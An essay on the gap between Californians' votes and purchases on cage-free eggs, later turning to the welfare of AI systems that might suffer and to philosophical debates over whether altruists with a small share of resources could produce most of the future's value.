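California's voters have acted on their disapproval twice. In 2008, about 63% of them voted to ban small cages for hens. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk points out in *Why don't people vote like they shop* that 90% to 95% of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from such cages. In 2018, about 63% also voted for Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, and of pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, even if the farm is in another state.

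*Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) matched the 2018 Proposition 12 results in 18,837 precincts to sales records from nearby shops. On average 62% of voters supported the measure, but only 15% of the eggs sold that year were cage-free. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen.

### Free-riding

Vukina and colleagues think most of this gap is free-riding. In their model, λ is the most a person would pay to prevent the sale of one dozen eggs from caged hens. In a shop, her choice affects only the dozen she buys, so she chooses cage-free eggs if

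λ > p,

where p is the difference in price. A ban costs her the same p, but it also stops N other people from buying eggs from caged hens. She votes for it if

λ(1 + N) > p.

If p is $1.37 and there are a million other buyers, she should vote for the ban even if λ is only one seven-thousandth of a cent. Better lives for hens are then a moral public good, and a ban works like the binding agreements that Forethought describes.

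The model can reproduce the California figures. Suppose 38% of people don't care about caged hens at all, and the rest would pay amounts spread evenly between nothing and $1.81 a dozen. Then 62% vote for the ban and 15% buy cage-free eggs. But this is weak support for the model, because it has two adjustable numbers and only two percentages to match.

Comparing precincts doesn't show what causes the gap either. The gap was wider where cage-free eggs cost more, as the model predicts, but only by about one percentage point for a typical difference in price. It was about 11 points narrower where the share of voters registered with right-leaning parties was 19 points higher. Those precincts probably gave the ban fewer votes, which would narrow the gap whatever caused it. Free-riding should also widen the gap as a ban covers more people, but Vukina and colleagues acknowledge that a single statewide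 vote can't test this.

### An experiment with cookies

*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested it by varying group size. Participants could use real money to buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, or a snack without animal products, or they could buy nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

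In the basic version, about 80% of the people who had picked the cheaper cookie voted to ban it, so the gap between votes and purchases can't come only from vegans voting on eggs they would never buy. Lusk also reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop* that the gap was wider in the small groups than in the large ones, the opposite of what free-riding predicts.

This result is weaker evidence against the free-riding explanation than it looks, because participants may have seen little difference between banning five cookies and banning fifty. A hen lays roughly 300 eggs a year, so if each cookie contained half an egg, banning five would spare one hen about three days in a cage, and banning fifty would spare her about a month. By comparison, Californians eat about 12 billion eggs a year, which takes around 40 million hens.

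The experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that votes are insincere. One voter among millions almost never decides an election, so she can choose the nobler option without expecting her vote to cost her anything. In a group of five, if the others are equally likely to vote either way, her vote decides the result 37.5% of the time. In a group of fifty, it does so about 11% of the time. If people had chosen the nobler option only because their votes were unlikely to matter, they should have chosen it less often in the small groups.

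California's own history also counts against cheap talk. Vukina and colleagues list studies which found that the 2008 measure, in force from 2015, raised the state's egg prices by somewhere between 14% and 70%. Californians had been paying those prices for almost four years when they passed Proposition 12 by a similar margin. (Few of them could have known how much of the price was due to the law, and even an extra $1.08 a dozen, the highest estimate, comes to only $27 a year for the average person.)

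Answering a survey requires even less sacrifice than voting. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people come to care about other beings, 47% of American adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though presumably very few of them were ready to stop eating meat.

Some shoppers don't know what they are buying. In the same survey, 75% said they usually bought products from animals that had been treated humanely, which can't be true if most of those animals came from factory farms. *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California* (Lusk, 2010) found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose in San Francisco and Oakland when newspapers covered the 2008 measure. In an auction described in Faunalytics' *Presentation For The American Dairy Science Association*, most of 300 consumers would pay extra for cage-free eggs when the eggs differed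 only in how the hens had lived.

But in the cookie experiment, even when the labels were clear, the share of people who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of snacks sold that contained cage-free eggs. Lusk and his co-authors suspected that people want different things as shoppers and as voters.

Some participants also disliked the result of their own group's vote. After a ban, 22% to 43% of those who had bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. They may have voted without thinking about the price, or preferred to go without if everyone else did too.

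My guess is that free-riding and ignorance both matter and that cheap talk matters less. Whatever the mix, household budgets from 2018 would have been a poor guide to which eggs Californians eat now. Barnett is right that people rarely pay more for animals' sake when they shop individually, but the same people voted to impose the higher price on everyone, including themselves.

### A larger sacrifice in Switzerland

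In September 2022, by contrast, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment to end factory farming. It would have given farmers up to 25 years to meet at least the organic standards of 2018, and applied similar rules to imported animal products.

This would have cost much more than getting rid of cages. Switzerland had banned battery cages for hens decades earlier and already limited the number of animals on each farm, so it had already made the cheapest reforms. Organic products made up about 11% of Swiss food sales at the time. The amendment's share of the vote was more than three times as large, but it still lost.

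The costs would also have fallen on Swiss farmers. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so its voters could require larger pens without putting many local farmers out of business. Britain likewise found it easier to act against planters overseas than against its own cotton mills.

### Promises by food companies

Nearly half of American laying hens now live outside cages, almost four times the share in 2016, according to Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026*. Individual shoppers probably account for little of this change. At least nine states require eggs sold there to be cage-free, and many restaurant chains and food manufacturers have promised to buy only cage-free eggs.

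The Humane League (2026) calculates that companies have kept 92% of the promises that were due by 2024. McDonald's and Starbucks had switched completely by then. Some companies with later deadlines have done worse. Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed their 2025 deadlines and removed the policies. Chick-fil-A says it may miss its end-of-2026 deadline because of bird flu (Fox News, *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*).

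The companies still have a much better record than the billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge, but their promise was far cheaper to keep. Tasting Table puts the average extra cost at 1.6 cents an egg, which a restaurant can easily absorb in the price of a breakfast. Campaigners also kept checking on the companies and published the names of those that fell behind.

Many cage-free hens live in crowded barns, so the improvement for hens is limited. Neither the cage-free promises nor the egg laws help chickens raised for meat, which farmers seldom keep in cages and which make up most of the land animals people kill.

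### What happened when eggs became expensive

The average US price of a dozen eggs reached a record $6.22 in March 2025, after bird flu killed millions of hens, according to CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production*. Nevada had suspended its cage-free law for 120 days in February, and Arizona postponed its own.

The Trump administration then tried to overturn other states' laws in court. It sued California in the summer of 2025, arguing that these laws had helped raise prices and that a 1970 federal egg inspection law overrides them (Capital Press, *Trump lawsuit narrows attack on California egg rules*, 2025). It sued Michigan on similar grounds in January 2026.

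Bird flu is a better explanation of the record price. Caged birds made up about 55% of the flock but roughly 75% of the birds lost to the disease, so cage-free farms were not the main source of the shortage. Prices fell sharply as farmers rebuilt their flocks (The Poultry Site, *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses*, 2026), while California and Michigan kept their laws.

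Courts have mostly left the state laws in place. The Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 by five votes to four in 2023. Law & Crime's *Judge nixes Trump lawsuit against agriculture rules* reports that a judge dismissed the California case in March 2026 because the federal government hadn't shown that the law harmed it. Another judge dismissed the Michigan case for the same reason in October. But that month the California court allowed its case to continue and gave the state permission to appeal (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*).

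Congress could still override these laws. In April 2026 the House passed a farm bill, 224 to 200, that would stop states from applying their housing rules to livestock raised elsewhere. The Senate's draft left this out (Straight Arrow News, *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*). The two chambers still hadn't agreed on a bill in early December, partly because of disputes over livestock rules (Wyant 2026, *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0*).

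Some farmers now defend the laws. Michigan's egg producers spent millions of dollars converting their barns, and their trade association hopes any federal appeal will fail, according to Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026). IBTimes UK's *I Could Lose My Market* (2026) reports that Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer, gets about 5% more for pigs sold in California and fears losing that market if the House's version passes. Farmers who have paid to meet a standard have a financial reason to keep it, whether or not they care about the animals.

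### Would cheaper substitutes do more?

Laws and promises have changed how some animals live, but people keep eating more animals. A cheap enough substitute could reduce the number of farmed animals without anyone becoming kinder. This happened to working horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, mainly because tractors, lorries and cars did the work more cheaply.

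No substitute for meat has had that advantage yet. American shops sold about $1.2 billion of plant-based meat in 2024, down from about $1.4 billion in 2020. The 2024 figure was around 1% of their total meat sales, and plant-based meat cost well over 50% more per pound than ordinary meat. Revenue at Beyond Meat, one of the best-known producers, fell from $465 million in 2021 to $326 million in 2024.

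Price affects what people buy. In October 2023 the supermarket Lidl cut the prices of most of its own-brand plant-based products in Germany to match the animal products they imitate. About six months later it reported that sales of the range had risen by more than 30%, though some of the increase may have come from customers switching from other shops or brands.

But equal prices may not be enough. In a 2020 study, Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Lusk asked Americans to choose between burgers in a hypothetical shop. When all the burgers cost the same, 72% of those who chose one picked ordinary beef, 23% picked one of two plant-based kinds and 5% picked meat grown from cells. Beef kept most of the market even when the alternatives were half the price. Participants chose from descriptions without tasting the burgers, so a substitute that people couldn't tell from beef might do much better.

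Cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, could be that substitute, but it remains rare and expensive. In 2024 a butcher in Singapore began selling shredded chicken with only 3% cultivated cells for 7.20 Singapore dollars per 120 grams, several times the usual price of chicken. By late 2025 seven American states had banned the sale of cultivated meat, two of them temporarily. Ranchers lobbied for some of these bans, and such laws could keep cultivated meat from shoppers who want it even if it becomes cheaper.

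Technology and moral concern can also work together. Hatcheries in Germany used to kill tens of millions of male chicks a year. The German government waited until engineers had developed machines that identify male embryos before they hatch, at a cost of a cent or two per egg sold, and then banned the killing from 2022. Few hatcheries would have bought the machines without public pressure. Moral appeals seem to achieve most when the more humane method costs a little more than the old one. People will adopt a cheaper method without being persuaded, and most will vote against a much more expensive one, as the Swiss did.

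### Minds that customers never see

AI systems that can suffer, if companies ever build them, would be in a similar position to hens. A tax return prepared by a suffering system would look the same as any other, so customers would have to trust a label. Many who cared would still buy the cheaper service because one purchase changes so little. They might still vote for a rule that bound everyone, if it cost them about as much as cage-free eggs do.

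Such a rule would have to cover what companies sell as well as what they run at home, because they can move computing work to another country much faster than farmers can move barns. California's 2008 measure applied only to hens in California. Egg farmers there feared that cheap eggs from other states would put them out of business, so in 2010 the legislature also banned the sale of eggs that didn't meet the state's standard.

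Inspectors would also need something to measure, and nobody knows what that would be for a digital mind. California could require farmers to give each hen at least 116 square inches, and later 144, because anyone can measure a cage and see whether the hen can turn around.

Cost might push companies towards using many small AI systems instead of fewer large ones, as it has pushed shoppers from beef to chicken. If small systems can suffer at all, many more minds could then be suffering without any increase in the industry's use of computing power.

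Reform could also come too slowly. Forethought points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900. By the time most people had an opinion about it, farmers had built their businesses around it. Eighteen years after California's first vote, about half of American laying hens still live in cages. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, so an industry that relied on AI systems that suffer could grow very large before voters heard of the problem.

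## Could a small moral share account for most of the value?

California's egg laws changed how millions of hens live at little cost to each resident. Christiano went further in *Why might the future be good?*, suspecting that altruists would produce most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

For that to be true, altruists have to do more than 99 times as much good with each unit of resources as other people do. Christiano first observes that this factor should be at least 1 by the altruists' own standards, since they could always copy what other people do. He then gives two further reasons for raising it from 1 to 99.

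One reason is that people who want good lives for themselves have little motive to create as many other people as they could, or to use resources efficiently for the sake of later generations. By Christiano's values, a nearly empty universe would waste almost all of its potential. The other reason is that self-interest doesn't lead anyone to make sure that new minds will be happy. He imagines a future in which nearly all resources support machines that feel nothing, or minds that crave survival but never experience joy. Such minds would have no selfish reason to make themselves happier. We could ignore this danger if productive minds were always happy, but he finds such a law of nature implausible.

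### Where a factor of 99 could come from

Suppose the resources that keep one person in extreme luxury could support a million modestly happy people. If the luxurious life is worth as much as 100 modest ones, an altruist gets 10,000 times as much value from the same resources. But a woman who wants endless copies of herself would also create many lives, and if the copies are happy, their lives count whatever her reasons for making them.

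| What the other 99% goes on | Value of moral spending per unit, compared with this | Share of all value that comes from the moral 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Happy copies of the owner, half as good per unit as what altruists create | 2 times | 2% |
| Happy lives a hundredth as good per unit | 100 times | 50% |
| One luxurious life in place of a million modest ones | 10,000 times | 99% |
| Shrines that nobody enjoys | No limit | 100% |

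The answer depends on which selfish wants the other 99% of the future's resources goes toward. If people's selfish wants run out, they won't spend 99% on themselves, and moral aims may get far more than 1%. People who want endless happy copies of themselves might well spend 99%, but that would create a lot of value. Christiano's claim is most likely to hold if the moral share is small and everyone else keeps buying things that add little to anybody's happiness, such as shrines or ever grander houses.

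Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect one use of resources to be many times as valuable as another, even when both involve happy minds. They suggest scoring a future from 0 to 1 on qualities such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, then multiplying the scores, so one very low score makes the whole value low. If private spending scores 0.5 on each of eight qualities and altruistic spending scores 0.9, altruistic spending is 1.8⁸, or about 110, times as valuable. But people who spend money on themselves also care about happiness and autonomy, so private spending may score higher. If it scores 0.7 on each quality, altruistic spending is only about seven times as valuable.

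Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that value per unit of resources is probably *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few uses are vastly better than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern. The evidence about experiences is thinner. In a survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky wrote that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. Taken literally, and assuming the bliss lasted five seconds, that makes each second worth about 60 million ordinary ones, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he would have made the trade. People's reports also leave out the energy or computing power needed to produce an experience, which affects value per unit of resources just as much as the experience's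 value does.

Someone unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should still expect the best use of resources to be, on average, many times as good as private spending. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is 10,000 times as good and a 90% chance that it is no better. On average it is then about 1,000 times as good, and the altruists' 1% of resources supplies about 91% of the expected value. But there is still a 90% chance that their share will supply only 1% of the actual value.

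Even if altruists produced nearly all the value, the future could still be far worse than it might have been. With a factor of 10,000, a world that puts all its resources to the best use is worth about 99 times as much as one that puts 1% to it. Each extra percentage point adds as much as the first, so Barnett's question about what people will buy becomes more important on Christiano's view. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds inadequate the argument that futures must be either extremely good or comparatively worthless because the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most. The arithmetic above supports that judgment, since futures that put 1%, 10% or 50% of resources to the best use differ greatly in value.

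### Happiness for oneself and happiness for others

Greenblatt and Barnett argued about this in 2024, under Barnett's post on the moral value of AI systems that don't share human preferences. Part of the post assumed *total utilitarianism*, which ranks outcomes by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so a new happy life counts as much as the same amount of happiness added to existing lives. Barnett had written that whether AI systems are conscious will depend mainly on what makes production efficient. Greenblatt objected that production was the wrong place to look for value, because he expected it to use only a tiny fraction of computing power. He thought that computation designed to contain good experiences could create far more value per unit of computing power.

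Barnett replied that he had worded this part of the post poorly and wasn't relying on workers being happy. He meant consumption, which aims to satisfy people's preferences, including their wish to be happy. People can pursue their own happiness as deliberately as altruists pursue the happiness of others. A utilitarian should value an AI's extremely intense pleasure equally whether the AI gives it to itself or another AI provides it out of kindness.

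He is right about that, so a factor of 99 has to come from how many minds people create and what those minds are like, not from the motive. Greenblatt answered that ten billion people who want good experiences only for themselves will create very few minds and so produce value very inefficiently.

Barnett used this point to argue against human control. He argued that a much larger population of unaligned AI systems, each with less to consume, could contain more happiness than a small human population made very rich by aligned AI. Greenblatt thought both amounts of happiness would be negligible compared with what people could produce by aiming directly at good experiences. He also doubted that AI systems trained by current methods would want experiences for themselves.

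Barnett answered that computation aimed at good experiences could also be consumption. In the broad sense economists use, this is true even if a woman fills a galaxy with happy strangers because she wants them to exist. In the narrower sense of private consumption, it is true only if the happy minds are herself or people close to her. Separating these two meanings resolves some of the disagreement. The rest is about whether selfish people will want to enlarge or copy themselves on a huge scale, and neither man had evidence about that. The exchange ended with Barnett asking Greenblatt for a concise statement of his assumptions.

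Greenblatt also suggested that altruists might end up with most of the resources they care about. Suppose they hold 10% of all wealth and want computing power, while the other 90% belongs to people competing for status. If the status seekers bid for land on Earth and the most impressive-looking stars, computing power will stay relatively cheap and the altruists can buy most of it. He admitted that fashion could instead lead status seekers to want computing power. The argument also fails if they want copies of themselves, because copies need computing power too.

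The altruists must also aim at the right thing. Greenblatt guessed that if two agents both try to create the best experiences, each could easily find the other's results 100 times less valuable than its own. Christiano needs a gap of almost exactly that size between altruists and everyone else, but it could just as easily exist between one altruist and another. If only a tenth of the moral 1% goes to what is really best, and the rest does no more good than private consumption, the required factor rises from 99 to 999.

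Greenblatt doubts that the moral share will be so small. He guessed that a future controlled by other humans would be 5% to 20% as valuable, from his perspective, as one that followed his own considered values. If nearly all value comes from resources used in ways he considers close to ideal, his guess implies that 5% to 20% of resources would be used that way.

### One value among a million

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, proposed a toy model of what happens to a rare value if humans lose control. In the model, there are a million possible values that someone with humanity's moral concepts might hold, and one of them is Shah's. Humans hold 1,000 of these values, including his, and give each the same weight, so his gets a thousandth of the resources. An unaligned AI holds a random selection of S values from the million. The chance that it holds Shah's is S/1,000,000, and if it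 does, his gets 1/S of the resources. His value's expected share under the AI is therefore one in a million, whatever S is, which is 1,000 times less than if humans stay in control.

If well-aimed spending is, by Shah's standards, more than 999 times as good per unit of resources as everything else, his thousandth produces most of the value. Losing it would then destroy most of what he cares about, even if private consumption barely changed.

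The model assumes that the AI draws its values at random, but Barnett expects AI systems trained on human writing to have preferences similar to those implicit in it. If there is a 50% chance that an AI picks up the actual human mix of values and a 50% chance that it draws at random, Shah's values get an expected share of about one in 2,000, and human control is only twice as good as AI control.

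Barnett asked whether Shah had the same worry about the next generation of humans. He pointed out that utilitarianism did not really exist as a cultural force 500 years ago, so it may be fragile among humans too. Shah answered that he would be worried about descendants who saw glory in war and in enslaving their enemies. But he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his.

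They also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that few humans are utilitarians. Barnett thought it meant that AI systems could easily be at least as utilitarian as humans. As an analogy, he said that humans aren't obsessed with building pyramids, so we have no reason to expect aliens to be less interested in pyramids than we are. Shah replied that nobody cares about maximising pyramids, whereas some humans are utilitarians, probably partly because of their capacity for pleasure, pain and empathy. AI systems may lack some of these. Shah's reply is more relevant to Christiano's claim, which depends on there being at least a few committed altruists.

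Barnett and Shah disagreed partly because they meant different things by "unaligned AI". Barnett's typical unaligned AI is like an employee who doesn't share the employer's goals but is still docile and fits into the surrounding culture. Shah had imagined something much stranger, and said he might well agree with Barnett if Barnett meant systems on which alignment work had largely succeeded.

### Could self-interest get there alone?

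Forethought asks whether people could reach a mostly great future, one at least half as valuable as the best feasible future, if nobody aimed at the good. The argument that they could relies on an analogy with wealth. Very few people have tried to make the whole world rich. People mostly tried to enrich themselves and their families, found that trade and cooperation helped, and left humanity far wealthier than it was a few centuries ago. Perhaps people who seek their own happiness could fill the future with happiness in the same way.

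This might work if two philosophical claims are true. The first is that the value of the future is the total wellbeing in it. The second is that goodness is a property that people notice directly in their experiences, so anyone who has a truly good experience becomes more likely to believe it is good. Selfish people would then discover the same superb experiences and seek them out. Forethought sees some merit in both claims but thinks nobody should be confident in either.

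Even if both are true, the best experiences may be too alien for any existing person to have, just as a bat can't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. A selfish person won't pay for a joy that only some other kind of being can feel. She may also refuse, perhaps reasonably, to turn herself into a machine for producing pleasure.

If either claim is false, self-interest does worse. Self-interested people have no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and they have a reason to create useful digital servants even if those servants have poor lives. Nature and beauty may also have value even when they benefit no one, and in that case nobody would protect them out of self-interest.

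People may still produce some valuable things, such as knowledge or great feats of engineering, as a means to something else. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because being well read is useful to him. Bob will have a decent library, but Alice will own far more books. Similarly, a selfish civilisation might be vastly better than today's world and still miss most of what was possible.

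### How the answer depends on ethics

Total utilitarianism gives Christiano's claim its strongest support. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Altruists who filled 1% of those galaxies, or 200 million, with happy people would contribute vastly more than contented owners who stayed in the Milky Way and left the rest empty, however many such owners there were.

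*Critical-level* views count a life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. In the earlier choice between a million modest lives, each worth 1, and one luxurious life worth 100, a critical level of 2 would make each modest life count as −1 and the million together as −1 million, while the luxurious life would count as 98. On this view, an altruist who followed total utilitarianism could do enormous harm by creating the modest lives, and private luxury would be better.

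Other views hold that value levels off. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. As an illustration, they score it at 80% of the best feasible future on views where value has an upper limit, and at 0.01% on a view where it has none. On the first kind of view, private consumption could supply much of the value even if altruists did nothing. The phrase "most of the value" also becomes ambiguous. Suppose private consumption and moral spending would each achieve 80% alone, and 90% together. Moral spending then adds 80 points if it is counted first and 10 if it is counted second.

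Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many such views are plausible. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over so small a change, so twice the resources are still about twice as good. To avoid this, the limit must apply to the difference humanity makes. They think views of this kind have serious problems. For example, such a view can favour an option that gives the universe as a whole a worse chance of turning out well. Someone who cares mainly about what happens to humanity may be willing to accept that.

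If the lives of people who already exist matter most, moral spending can do a great deal of good now and much less later. On the common assumption that each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the donor's income. That is enough to meet Christiano's threshold without creating new people. But if AI makes everyone rich, the factor falls towards 1. Greenblatt points out that someone with this view who also thinks twice the happiness is always twice as good might want to fill the universe with happy copies of existing people, though he adds that hardly anyone means this in practice.

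On views that give great weight to harm, moral spending may do the most good by changing the rest of the economy. Suppose private consumption takes 99% of all resources and causes suffering in the minds that produce the goods, and that preventing this suffering would take 1% more resources than private consumption already uses. Altruists could then prevent all of it with 0.99% of all resources, and each unit they used would prevent the suffering caused by 100 units of private consumption.

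Some views also count good and bad things separately, with an upper limit on each. Suppose the two limits are equally large, and one star system of utopia or misery is enough to get more than halfway to the corresponding limit. Forethought calculates that a civilisation spread across all 10²² reachable stars would then lose more than half of the possible value if a single star's worth of resources went to bad things. Altruists with this view would care much more about preventing that disaster, whether it came from cruelty, neglect or a threat that someone carried out, than about adding happy lives.

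Someone unsure which of these views is right has to decide how to weigh them. If she treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view, learning that the universe is a billion times larger would lead her to give total utilitarianism a billionth of its former weight in choices of a fixed size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd. They think the more plausible methods give extra weight to views on which value has no limit, at least when choosing among futures that are all better than extinction. That favours Christiano's claim, but they consider such comparisons too difficult to support strong conclusions.
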